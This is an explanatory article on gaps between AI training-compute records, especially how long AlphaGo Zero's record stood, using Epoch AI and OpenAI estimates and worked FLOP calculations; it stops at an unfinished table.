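# How long AI records have stood: gaps between record systems, and the case of AlphaGo Zero

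## What a record system, a gap and a plateau are

Researchers often chart the progress of artificial intelligence by its records, such as the largest system trained so far, the strongest Go program or the best score on a test. These records come at uneven intervals, and a few have stood for years, though on a chart covering enough years they tend to look like a smooth climb. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, set a record that stood unusually long. Silver and Hassabis (2017) announced the program for DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in *AlphaGo Zero* on 18 October 2017.

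Training AlphaGo Zero took more computation than any earlier published system had needed, and for years afterwards nobody published a system that had clearly used more, even though the field seemed at the time to be growing faster than ever. By one set of estimates, the record stood until August 2021. *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, an OpenAI blog post from May 2018, estimated that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero. Doubling every two years, as in Moore's law, the rule of thumb for computer chips, would have given only a sevenfold increase (OpenAI, 2018). *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) called the growth "astoundingly fast".

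If the doubling had continued, the record would have been more than 500 times higher by May 2020, when OpenAI published its language model GPT-3. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) cites a count by Alex Lyzhov in which GPT-3, the largest system of 2020, needed only 1.5 times as much computation as AlphaGo Zero. OpenAI aimed for estimates that were right to within a factor of two or three, so a ratio of 1.5 cannot show which system used more computation.

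AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself. Earlier versions of AlphaGo, including the one that beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, had started from the games of human experts. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave the new program only the rules and started it on random moves. Its single neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. A search through possible continuations uses these numbers to pick a move, usually a much stronger one than the network would have picked alone. Training adjusts the network to better match the search's choices and predict the winner of each game, so the next round of search starts from a better network. DeepMind's first training run lasted about three days and 4.9 million games, and the resulting program won 100 games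 to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. The second run, which holds the compute record, used a network with twice as many blocks and lasted about 40 days and 29 million games.

### Records and the time between them

A *record system* is a system that beats every earlier one on a stated measure at the date of its publication. *Records in a changing world*, a paper on the statistics of records, defines a record as an extreme value relative to everything that came before it, with no fixed threshold. Beating a human champion is therefore a milestone but not necessarily a record, since an earlier program may already have been stronger. Sevilla and colleagues apply the same definition to computation. Their "record-setting models" are those that used more of it than any previously released model. Because only released systems count, a system that its owner keeps private never enters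 the list, and one that finished training in spring but was released in autumn sets its record in autumn.

A *gap* is the time from one record system to the next on the same measure. If records fall at dates t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on, the gap after record number k is tₖ₊₁ − tₖ. Statisticians call this the "age" of a record, the term used in *Statistical properties of avalanches via the c-record process* (2021). They usually count it in entries of a series, such as daily temperatures, but gaps between AI systems are measured in calendar months, so two gaps of equal length can include very different numbers of attempts. For example, the strongest Go program before AlphaGo Zero was AlphaGo Master, another DeepMind version, which won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals in January 2017. AlphaGo Zero followed in October, a gap of nine months.

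An *open gap* is a gap that has not ended, so only its minimum length is known. If the latest record is two years old today, the gap is at least two years long, and listing it as a two-year gap would be a mistake. Leaving it out would also be a mistake, because longer gaps are more likely to still be open when the list is made.

A chart of the best value so far looks like a staircase. *Record statistics of a strongly correlated time series* (2017) describes the pattern: the record value stays fixed for a while, then jumps when a new entry breaks it. The gap is the length of a step, regardless of its height. A *plateau* is a stretch in which the best result hardly improves, even if small new records are set, so it depends on the heights of the steps. An invented example shows how much gaps and plateaus can differ. Suppose the best value of some measure doubles every year on average. We can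 compare that steady growth with two other histories.

| Best value so far | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady doubling | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| One large jump | 1 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Many small records | 1 | 2 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.4 |

In the history with one large jump, the record of year 1 stands for four years. In year 3 the best value is 16, twice what steady doubling would have produced, but an observer sees an open gap of two years and might well conclude that progress has stopped. This history falls behind steady doubling only after year 4, and the new record of year 5 brings it level again. Average growth over the five years exactly matches the trend, which is the growth rate found by fitting a line through many systems over time.

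The history of many small records has no gap longer than a year, but it does have a plateau. Its best value rises by only a fifth from year 1 to year 5, whereas doubling every year would have multiplied it by 16. You need the record values as well as their dates to see the plateau, because a count of records alone would make this history look more active than the other.

The flat years after the large jump also fit the definition of a plateau, because nothing improves during them, even though the jump just before them keeps the average up. A flat stretch is therefore weak evidence about the pace of progress unless we know what came before it. The choice of starting year can change the conclusion. For example, the same history shows no growth when measured from year 1 to year 4. "Hardly improves" is also vague, so anyone who claims a plateau has to say how small an improvement counts as hardly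 any, and over how long.

### Inputs and results

All of this depends on the measure used, which can be an input measure, of what went into a system, or a result measure, of how well the system performs. OpenAI named algorithmic innovation, data and computation as the three factors behind progress, and tracked computation because it is "unusually quantifiable".

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a system. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. (FLOP/s is a speed, the number of operations per second.) Because the totals are so large, OpenAI counted in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, which *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) converts as 10¹⁵ × 24 × 3,600 = 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. OpenAI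 put AlexNet at 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, or about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. By OpenAI's estimate, AlphaGo Zero used about 300,000 times as much, which is roughly 1,700 petaflop/s-days, or 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

The *doubling time* is the time a growing quantity takes to double. A doubling time of d months means growth by a factor of 2^(12/d) a year, so OpenAI's 3.4 months means a little over elevenfold growth a year. Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of about six months for 2010 to 2022, which is fourfold a year. Over four years, the first rate gives growth of about 18,000-fold and the second 256-fold. How long a gap between records seems therefore depends heavily on which rate one expected to continue.

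The usual measure of results in games is the *Elo rating*, a score of playing strength in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts their results against each other. On the scale that DeepMind used for its Go programs, a lead of 200 points corresponds to a 75% chance of winning. AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185 points and AlphaGo Master 4,858. By the standard Elo formula, a player with this 327-point lead should win about 87 games in 100. AlphaGo Zero won 89 games in a 100-game match against AlphaGo Master, although at a much slower pace of play than in the games used for the ratings. Only differences between ratings are meaningful. Goodhill's *This Google AI just thrashed its former self at Go* gave the best human player, Ke Jie, a rating of about 3,700, which can be compared with AlphaGo Zero's only to the extent that the two scales match.

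For most other systems the result measure is a test score, often the share of questions a system answers correctly. Such a score has a ceiling, so when the best system already gets 95% right, a successor can improve on it by at most five points. Small improvements near the top of a test are therefore partly due to this ceiling. One way around it is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score per language model.

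One system can hold an input record for years and lose a result record within weeks. An input record falls only when somebody decides to use more of the input than anyone has before, while a result record falls to any improvement, including a cleverer method that uses less of it. AlphaGo Zero comes close to an example. In December 2017, about seven weeks after its announcement, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaZero, a more general program that learned chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go. AlphaZero beat AlphaGo Zero at Go by 60 games to 40.

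AlphaZero's opponent in that match was the version of AlphaGo Zero from the three-day run. The team did not play AlphaZero against the 40-day version. It noted that AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero were ultimately trained for 100 times as long, and it chose not to repeat that effort. The match shows that a published standard of play lasted seven weeks, while the compute record stood. It does not show that AlphaZero was the strongest Go program at the time. A list with "AlphaGo Zero" as a single entry would therefore show a seven-week gap in playing strength that the evidence does not support.

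Research can also be very important without approaching an input record. OpenAI listed several recent examples, including *Attention Is All You Need*, the June 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the network design behind later language models such as GPT-3. OpenAI estimated the Transformer's training compute at 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about 1/20,000 of AlphaGo Zero's, so it doesn't appear on a chart of compute records for 2017, which AlphaGo Zero tops.

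### Why gaps matter

A long gap between records can occur without a slowdown across the field. Lyzhov argued in 2021 that the growth of training compute had stalled almost as soon as OpenAI described it, and by his figures the doubling time between 2018 and 2020 was more than two years. That may be a fair description of the largest runs, but it is less clear that it describes the field, since records are set by whoever is willing to spend the most. For this reason, Sevilla and colleagues warn against fitting trends to record-setting compute budgets, which are likely to be dominated by outliers, or systems far from the trend. In their view, such records reflect expensive efforts to push the state of the art more than the general rise in compute.

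The trend matters because people use it to predict the future of AI. OpenAI saw it as a reason to prepare for systems far beyond those of 2018. In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, Garfinkel observed that people commonly took the same data as evidence that extremely capable systems would arrive sooner, but argued that the data could just as easily support the opposite conclusion. Carey expected growth at that rate to become unaffordable before long. If he was right, we should expect a long gap after a very large training run, and that gap would reflect budgets more than a shortage of ideas.

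People also use past gaps to guess when the next record system will come. If records on some measure have fallen about every eight months and the latest is ten months old, the next one can seem overdue. The guess is reliable only to the extent that the gaps are regular. AlphaGo Zero broke AlphaGo Master's compute record after nine months, and a forecaster who expected the same gap again would have predicted the next record system for the summer of 2018.

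## How to list the record systems and measure the gaps

The guess that a record would be broken in the summer of 2018 was based on one earlier gap between records. A full list of records would have shown how much the gaps vary, but compiling one involves several choices, each of which can add or remove a record. For training compute, the usual starting point is the database of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. The database grew out of a dataset that Sevilla and colleagues collected and now covers more than 3,500 models.

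### Systems, dates and values

We compare systems by training compute, measured in FLOP, and can look for records in any of three groups defined by Epoch AI. Its "notable" models advanced the state of the art, were highly cited, had over a million monthly users, were historically significant or cost over a million dollars to develop. Its "frontier" models were in the top 10 by training compute at release, and its "large-scale" models used more than 10²³ FLOP. The large-scale group doesn't suit a long history, because no system before 2017 comes near its threshold. Either of the other groups will do, since a system that used more compute than all earlier ones is always in the top 10 at release.

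Counting a narrower set of systems produces a different list of records. AlexNet, where OpenAI's trend starts, never held the record in Epoch AI's data because SB-LM, a statistical language model from 2007, had used about three times as much computation. Counting only neural networks wouldn't clearly make AlexNet a record holder either. An image-recognition network published eleven weeks earlier has a slightly higher computation estimate, though the difference is too small to trust.

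The next choice is whether to date each system by the end of its training, its announcement or its publication. An announcement can come before training ends, as when Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth in April 2025 while still training it. Since records count from release, the publication dates in Epoch AI's data are the natural choice, but some of them are placeholders. Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide* gives a system the 15th if only the month is known, and 1 July if only the year is known. A 1 July placeholder can be up to six months off, so a gap between two of them can be off by up to a year. An error that large matters little when the gap is decades long, but it would make a measured gap of nine months unreliable.

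Each system then needs a value for its training compute. Some developers report it, but usually somebody has to estimate it. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes Epoch AI's data, describes the methods. The preferred one is to count operations. A language model needs roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the network) for each token, or piece of text, that it trains on. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives 6 × 1.75 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10¹¹ ≈ 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP, close to Epoch AI's figure of 3.1 × 10²³.

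The other main method estimates training compute from the hardware. Suppose a laboratory reports training a model on 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 45 days. Each chip can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and if the run achieved 40% of that, the total is about 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The 40% is an assumption; at 30% the total would be 3.5 × 10²⁵, and at 50% it would be 5.8 × 10²⁵.

When even the hardware is secret, Epoch AI sometimes estimates a language model's training compute from its test scores. It compares them with the scores of models whose training compute it knows, and takes the median of the estimates from the different tests. In a check on models with known compute, this method was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. It put DeepSeek-V2 at 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP when the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴.

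The list of records also depends on which operations count. Sevilla and colleagues count only the final training run, because papers often leave out the trial runs developers use to settle on a design. A company could therefore use more computation on a project than any rival and still not appear as a record-setter.

### How large a lead should count

Our World in Data gives 90% error ranges for Epoch AI's three confidence labels: a factor of 3 either way for "confident" values, 10 for "likely" ones and 31 for "speculative" ones. Many successive records differ by small factors compared with these ranges, so a list needs a margin, the factor by which a new system must beat the standing record.

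If the errors in two "confident" estimates are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the error in their ratio is √2 times as wide on that scale as the error in either one. For 95% confidence that the newer system used more, its estimate therefore has to be higher by a factor of 3^√2, or about 4.7.

A margin that strict would exclude many real records and lengthen the gaps between the rest. A twofold margin seems a reasonable compromise, since Sevilla and colleagues expect most of their estimates to be within a factor of about two of the true value. It still includes some records that better data would remove. A measure with much smaller errors, such as a test score, needs only a much smaller margin.

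Sort the systems by date, then go down the list and keep only those that beat the last record kept by the margin. Comparing each system with the last record kept lets several small steps add up to a new record. If two systems from the same day qualify, keep the larger. Then subtract each record's date from the next one's, and mark the gap after the last record as open.

### Training-compute records since 1950

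The following list uses Epoch AI's values. Any increase counts as a record in the fourth column, but a record in the fifth must be at least a doubling, and a dash marks systems that fall short.

| System | Published | FLOP | Gap, any increase | Gap, twofold margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theseus (maze-solving mouse) | July 1950 | 4.0 × 10¹ | 6.5 years | 6.5 years |
| Perceptron Mark I (images) | January 1957 | 6.9 × 10⁵ | 2.1 years | 2.1 years |
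| Pandemonium (Morse code) | February 1959 | 6.0 × 10⁸ | 14 months | 28.3 years |
| Perceptron (1960) | March 1960 | 7.2 × 10⁸ | 27.2 years | – |
| NetTalk (pronunciation) | June 1987 | 2.8 × 10¹⁰ | 2.5 years | 2.5 years |
| AT&T digit recogniser | 27 November 1989 | 1.8 × 10¹¹ | 4 days | 4 days |
| Zip CNN (postcodes) | 1 December 1989 | 1.5 × 10¹² | 2.4 years | 2.4 years |
| TD-Gammon (backgammon) | May 1992 | 1.8 × 10¹³ | 2.6 years | 8.6 years |
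| Predictive Coding NN (text) | December 1994 | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 3.0 years | – |
| LSTM (sequences) | November 1997 | 3.2 × 10¹³ | 3.0 years | – |
| Neural LM (language) | November 2000 | 6.3 × 10¹⁵ | 6.6 years | 6.6 years |
| SB-LM (language) | June 2007 | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ | 5.6 years | 7.0 years |
| DistBelief NNLM (language) | January 2013 | 2.6 × 10¹⁸ | 17 months | – |
| SPPNet (images) | June 2014 | 3.4 × 10¹⁸ | 3 months | 3 months |
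| VGG16 (images) | 4 September 2014 | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 6 days | 6 days |
| Seq2Seq LSTM (translation) | 10 September 2014 | 5.6 × 10¹⁹ | 3 months | 3 months |
| SNM-skip (language) | December 2014 | 3.0 × 10²⁰ | 10 months | 14 months |
| AlphaGo Fan (Go) | October 2015 | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 4 months | – |
| AlphaGo Lee (Go) | January 2016 | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 8 months | 8 months |
| GNMT (translation) | September 2016 | 6.6 × 10²¹ | 19 months | 3.0 years |
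| ResNeXt-101 (images)* | May 2018 | 8.7 × 10²¹ | 17 months | – |
| Megatron-BERT (language)* | September 2019 | 2.2 × 10²² | 1 month | 1 month |
| T5-11B (language)* | 23 October 2019 | 3.3 × 10²² | 7 days | – |
| AlphaStar (StarCraft II)* | 30 October 2019 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 7 months | 7 months |
| GPT-3 (language)* | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 16 months | 16 months |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (language) | October 2021 | 8.6 × 10²³ | 6 months | 6 months |
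| PaLM (language) | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 11 months | 11 months |
| GPT-4 (language) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 9 months | 9 months |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (language) | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 14 months | 14 months |
| Grok 3 (language) | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 5 months | open, over 16 months by July 2026 |
| Grok 4 (language) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | open, about 12 months by July 2026 | – |

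The rows from October 2021 onwards cover only systems trained on one of the three largest clusters of their time, counted in chips. A record set on fewer chips could be missing, so the 16-month gap after GPT-3 may be too long. Epoch AI's separate list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP provides a check for the years after GPT-4. It would add only GPT-4 Turbo, whose estimated training compute is 5% higher than GPT-4's.

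The twelve records up to 2007 came 5.2 years apart on average, and the nineteen from 2013 to 2025 about eight months apart. Training compute did grow more slowly in the early period. Sevilla and colleagues found that it doubled about every 21 months before 2010, roughly in step with Moore's law. But the early gaps are also less certain, because Epoch AI has compute estimates for only half of the twenty systems it lists between the 1960 perceptron and NetTalk in 1987. One of the systems with an estimate, a back-propagation network from October 1986, missed the record by 7%.

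The 27-year gap also began with a very high record, the 1960 perceptron. Sevilla and colleagues' slow trend, extended from its 1952 starting value, doesn't reach the perceptron's level until about 1978. The time the rest of the field took to catch up with that one system therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the gap. Only the remaining third or so needs another explanation, such as missing data or weak interest in large neural networks.

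Since 2021 the gaps have been much more even, at between 5 and 14 months, but the jumps in computation have varied widely. GPT-4 used about eight times as much computation as PaLM, Gemini Ultra only 2.4 times as much as GPT-4, and Grok 3 at least seven times as much as Gemini Ultra.

AlphaGo Zero is missing from the table because Epoch AI's figure for it here is 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a tenth of GNMT's. OpenAI's estimate was about 230 times higher, and Epoch AI has elsewhere described AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero as the first models above 10²³ FLOP. The low figure is about what it would take to update AlphaGo Zero's network, excluding the games it played to produce its training data. Epoch AI attributes most of the two systems' training compute to those games, so the higher estimates are more plausible as totals. Using them would remove some or all of the starred rows, which fall in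 the period the next section examines.

### What a different date or margin does to a gap

The date assigned to a system can greatly change the measured gaps between records, as AlphaGo Master shows. It played its winning games against professionals in January 2017, but Epoch AI dates it to 19 October 2017, one day after AlphaGo Zero. Suppose the higher compute estimates for both systems are right. If Master counts from its games, it ended GNMT's record after about three months and then held the record for nine. If it counts from 19 October, it came a day too late to hold the record, and GNMT's record lasted almost thirteen months, about four times as long.

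The choice of margin can matter as much. With a twofold margin, Gemini Ultra narrowly counts as GPT-4's successor, so GPT-4's record lasted nine months. The stricter margin of 4.7 excludes Gemini Ultra and extends GPT-4's record to 23 months, until Grok 3. Either number is defensible, because Epoch AI labels its estimates for both GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra "low-precision".

Grok 4's place on the list is even less secure. It leads Grok 3 by a factor of 1.4 in the table, but Epoch AI's other list puts Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which cuts the lead to 9%. Epoch AI also rates the Grok 4 figure as speculative. Under the published error range, the true value could be anywhere from 1.6 × 10²⁵ to 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and the low end is below GPT-4's figure. I would not draw strong conclusions from the five months between the two Groks.

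This fragility is another reason not to fit trends to record-setters alone, which Sevilla and colleagues warn against. In their data, removing AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero raises the number of records between 2016 and 2022 from seven to nine, because four systems that the pair had kept off the list become records. An outlier therefore adds an extreme point to the fit and removes ordinary ones. The fit is also very uncertain with so few points, and for the list of seven, Sevilla and colleagues give a 95% range of 2.3 to 19.3 months for the doubling time. Epoch AI now prefers to fit the running top 10, which a single huge system affects less.

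### The open gap since July 2025

In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and no public estimate had put a 2026 model above it. Epoch AI reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, the largest run would have reached about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by July 2026. Either the largest runs stopped growing, or someone has done a larger one that the public doesn't know about.

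Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February. So a newer and better model may not have used more compute, and the flagship models released since Grok 4 have not necessarily broken its training compute record.

Still, missing disclosure could produce the same gap without any slowdown. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) notes that developers often don't disclose the exact training compute of frontier models. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models that it believed had used at least 10²⁵ FLOP, but it could give no figure for eight of them, including OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The procedure above misses any model without a figure, however large its training run was.

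The problem is probably worse for recent systems. Working backwards from test scores used to fill many of the blanks, but Epoch AI does not use that method for "reasoning" models such as o1, because their scores reflect the extra computation they do when answering a question as well as their training. As more leading models work this way, outsiders lose the only method that required just a working product from the developer.

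The laboratories' resources also suggest larger training runs, but only indirectly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and expects OpenAI and Anthropic to keep growing their compute faster than the world total in 2026. Those totals include compute for research and for serving users, so a company could double its compute without training a larger model. Epoch AI also projected from past growth that about 30 models would pass 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, but that projection isn't evidence that the growth continued.

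I think missing disclosure explains this gap at least as well as smaller training runs do, and we can't tell the two apart from the public data. This also makes it less safe to treat an open gap as a minimum length, as is usually done. If a developer reveals next year that a model from January 2026 used 10²⁷ FLOP, we will learn that Grok 4's gap ended after six months and that the twelve months in the table were wrong.

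## How long AlphaGo Zero held the record for training compute

AlphaGo Zero held the record for training compute for either about two years and seven months or almost four years, depending on whose estimates we use. The publication dates are known, but Silver and colleagues gave no total for the program's training compute, and the main outside estimates differ by a factor of up to two. GPT-3 used 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero by one estimate and slightly less by another.

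### Working out AlphaGo Zero's total

Most of the computation went into the 29 million games that AlphaGo Zero played against itself during the 40-day run. Before each move, the program ran 1,600 simulations. Each simulation followed a line of play to a position the search hadn't examined yet, and the network evaluated that position once. The total for these games is therefore the number of games, times the moves per game, times 1,600, times the operations in one network evaluation.

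One evaluation of the network takes about 3.3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, nearly all of it in 78 main layers. Each of these layers has 256 filters. At each of the 361 points on the 19 × 19 board, every filter computes a weighted sum over a 3 × 3 patch of the previous layer's 256 outputs. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* gives a formula for such layers, by which each one takes 2 × 3 × 3 × 256 × 256 × 361 ≈ 4.3 × 10⁸ operations. The 2 is there because multiplications and additions are counted separately.

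Silver and colleagues didn't report the average length of a game, so outsiders have guessed. The blog post *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018) uses 211 moves, and *Zero performance*, a programmer's post to a computer Go mailing list, assumes around 200.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Games of self-play | 29 million | AlphaGo Zero paper |
| Moves per game | 211 | Guess |
| Simulations per move | 1,600 | AlphaGo Zero paper |
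| Network evaluations per simulation | 1 | Approximation, probably a little high |
| FLOP per evaluation | 3.3 × 10¹⁰ | Calculation from the network's design |
| Total | 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP | Product of the above |

Several details could change this total. DeepMind tested the network in a 400-game match after every 1,000 training steps, which adds about 1.2 million games, or 4%. The 40-day run also used a transposition table, which lets a search recognise a position it reached earlier by a different order of moves. This presumably saved some evaluations, but Silver and colleagues don't report how many. The true average game length could be well above or below 211 moves. The program resigned games it was clearly losing, except in a tenth of all games, which it played to the end. But a game could last up to 722 moves, and the nearly random games early in training may have been long.

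Updating the network took very little compute by comparison. The run had 3.1 million training steps with 2,048 positions each, and training on a position takes about three times as many operations as evaluating it. That comes to 6.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about a five-hundredth of the total. It is close to the low figure in Epoch AI's data, which seems to leave out the self-play games.

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, instead counted the self-play and ignored the updates for small programs of the same type, which they trained on the board games Connect Four and Pentago. They did this because their programs ran the network forwards about 2,000 times for each backward pass, the step that works out how to adjust the network. AlphaGo Zero ran its network forwards roughly 1,500 times for each position it trained on, so ignoring the updates is reasonable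 here too.

Ideally, we would check the total against an estimate based on the hardware. Epoch AI tried both methods on a few models, and the results never differed by more than a factor of 1.7. But Silver and colleagues don't say how many machines played the games. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* estimates the number for the three-day run from the games played. One machine with four of Google's TPU chips took 0.4 seconds per move, so it could play 648,000 moves in three days, and 4.9 million games would have needed about 1,600 machines. That estimate already assumes 211 moves per game, so using it to check the total would be circular.

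*Zero performance* estimates from a speed test that a powerful gaming graphics card of the time would need 9.3 seconds per move. At 200 moves per game, playing AlphaGo Zero's 29 million training games on one such card would take about 1,700 years.

### OpenAI's estimate and the 2022 dataset

The 300,000-fold increase that OpenAI reported in 2018 implies a lower figure for AlphaGo Zero, 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP or a little more. OpenAI published worked calculations for most of the systems on its chart but none for AlphaGo Zero. Alex Lyzhov's *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* (2021) added later systems to the same chart. Lyzhov described 1.8 × 10²³ as slightly below AlphaGo Zero and 2.0 × 10²³ as about equal to it, so he seems to have read the chart's value as a little under 2 × 10²³.

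The total in the table would fall to OpenAI's range if the average game lasted only about 100 to 130 moves, which could be right if the program resigned early. A difference in counting could also explain the gap, since the total halves to 1.6 × 10²³ if we count a multiplication and the addition that goes with it as one operation. But OpenAI says it counted them separately, and I know of no evidence that it failed to do so here. It also confirmed most of its estimates with the systems' developers, so its figure may reflect information that outsiders lack.

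The dataset that Sevilla and colleagues released in 2022 had a higher value. In that dataset, AlphaGo Master, from January 2017, used about 22 times the training compute of any earlier system, and AlphaGo Zero used about twice as much as AlphaGo Master. The largest earlier system in the list above is GNMT, Google's translation system, at 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. Multiplying that by 22 gives about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP for AlphaGo Master, and doubling the result gives about 3 × 10²³ FLOP for AlphaGo Zero, close to the total in the table.

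The 22-fold jump is quite uncertain, partly because GNMT's training compute is uncertain. OpenAI calculated the compute for a smaller training run and scaled it up. The production system used 100 to 1,000 times as much data but went through it once instead of ten times, so it needed 10 to 100 times as much compute. OpenAI multiplied by the geometric mean, about 32, and got 79 petaflop/s-days, or 6.8 × 10²¹ FLOP. Multiplying by 100 instead would reduce AlphaGo Master's lead over GNMT to about 7-fold, while multiplying by 10 would increase it to about 70-fold.

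AlphaGo Master's figure is even harder to check. According to Silver and colleagues, it used the same network architecture, learning algorithm and search algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and also used hand-designed inputs. They don't give its number of games, training time or number of network blocks. A twofold difference between the two programs' figures is therefore weak evidence that AlphaGo Zero used more compute. If AlphaGo Master used more, it held the long record, and that record began nine months earlier.

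### AlphaStar and the misread chips

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, was the first serious candidate to break the record. DeepMind published the full version on 30 October 2019. Epoch AI's figure in the list above is 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, lower than any of the estimates for AlphaGo Zero that include its games. But a discussion under Lyzhov's post produced three very different totals.

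| Estimate | Agents | Days | TPUs per agent | Assumed peak speed per TPU (FLOP/s) | Share of peak used | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From DeepMind's first blog post | 600 | 14 | 16 | 4.2 × 10¹⁴ | 50% | 2.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Lyzhov, from the later paper | 12 | 44 | 32 | 4.2 × 10¹⁴ | 33% | 2.0 × 10²³ |
| Lyzhov's, after correction | 12 | 44 | 32 | about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ | 33% | 6 × 10²² |

The highest estimate is based on DeepMind's January 2019 blog post about an earlier version of AlphaStar. DeepMind wrote that it had run a "league" of agents, versions of the program that play one another, for 14 days with 16 TPUs per agent. The estimate assumes that all 600 agents trained for the full 14 days. Lyzhov objected that new agents had branched off from existing ones during the league, while older ones stayed on as fixed opponents. On his reading, the agents' training times add up to 14 days.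 The total would then be 600 times smaller, about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is less than GNMT's.

If the estimate of 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for AlphaStar had been right, AlphaGo Zero's record would have lasted 15 months. AlphaStar would then have held the record for more than three years, until PaLM passed it in April 2022 with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, though that difference is too small to be sure that PaLM used more compute.

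Lyzhov based his own estimate on DeepMind's later paper, in which 12 agents each trained on 32 TPUs for 44 days. A commenter then pointed out that he had confused chips with boards. The speed he used, 4.2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, was that of a whole board, which carries four TPU chips in this generation. AlphaStar's agents each had 32 chips, so the corrected total is about 6 × 10²² FLOP. Epoch AI's figure is nearly twice as high, which is what we would get if we assumed that the chips ran at 60% of their peak speed instead of 33%.

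This hardware detail determines whether AlphaStar broke AlphaGo Zero's record. If AlphaGo Zero used 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, then by Lyzhov's original figure, AlphaStar broke the record after almost exactly two years. By the corrected figure, AlphaStar used only 40% as much compute as AlphaGo Zero and did not break the record.

### From Meena to Megatron-Turing NLG

Google presented its chatbot Meena in January 2020, after training it for 30 days on 2,048 TPU cores. Lyzhov estimated 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which would also beat the lowest estimate for AlphaGo Zero. He seems to have made a similar mistake. His calculation assumes four cores per board, but each of the four chips on a board has two cores. With eight cores per board, Meena's total falls to about 9 × 10²² FLOP, well short of the record.

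GPT-3, published in May 2020, was a much stronger candidate to beat AlphaGo Zero, at 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. This figure is also more certain than the other estimates, because OpenAI published both the number of parameters and the amount of training text. Doubt about whether GPT-3 beat AlphaGo Zero therefore comes mainly from uncertainty in AlphaGo Zero's estimate.

Some later systems were much larger than GPT-3 but did not come near the record, so headlines about the largest model of the day are a poor guide to compute records. GShard, a Google translation model from June 2020, had 600 billion parameters, more than three times as many as GPT-3, but Lyzhov put its training compute at only 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP. GShard is a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only a small part of the network for each piece of text. By Lyzhov's figures, an ordinary 2.3-billion-parameter model that Google trained for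 comparison needed about ten times as much compute as GShard.

In the 2022 dataset, the record was broken in August 2021, probably by Jurassic-1 Jumbo, a language model that the Israeli company AI21 Labs released that month. It had 178 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. If it trained on as much text as GPT-3, the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token gives about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP, 2% more than the same formula gives for GPT-3. Jurassic-1 isn't in the list of records above, which may be missing systems from this period.

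The lead was much larger in October 2021, when Microsoft and Nvidia announced Megatron-Turing NLG, a 530-billion-parameter language model. Its training compute in the 2022 dataset is about four times AlphaGo Zero's, which implies roughly 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The list above has a lower value, 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, which is still more than two and a half times the total calculated here for AlphaGo Zero. By early 2022, five systems in the dataset, all language models, had passed AlphaGo Zero.

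### Two lengths for the same gap

| | Lyzhov's comparison | 2022 dataset |
|---|---|---|
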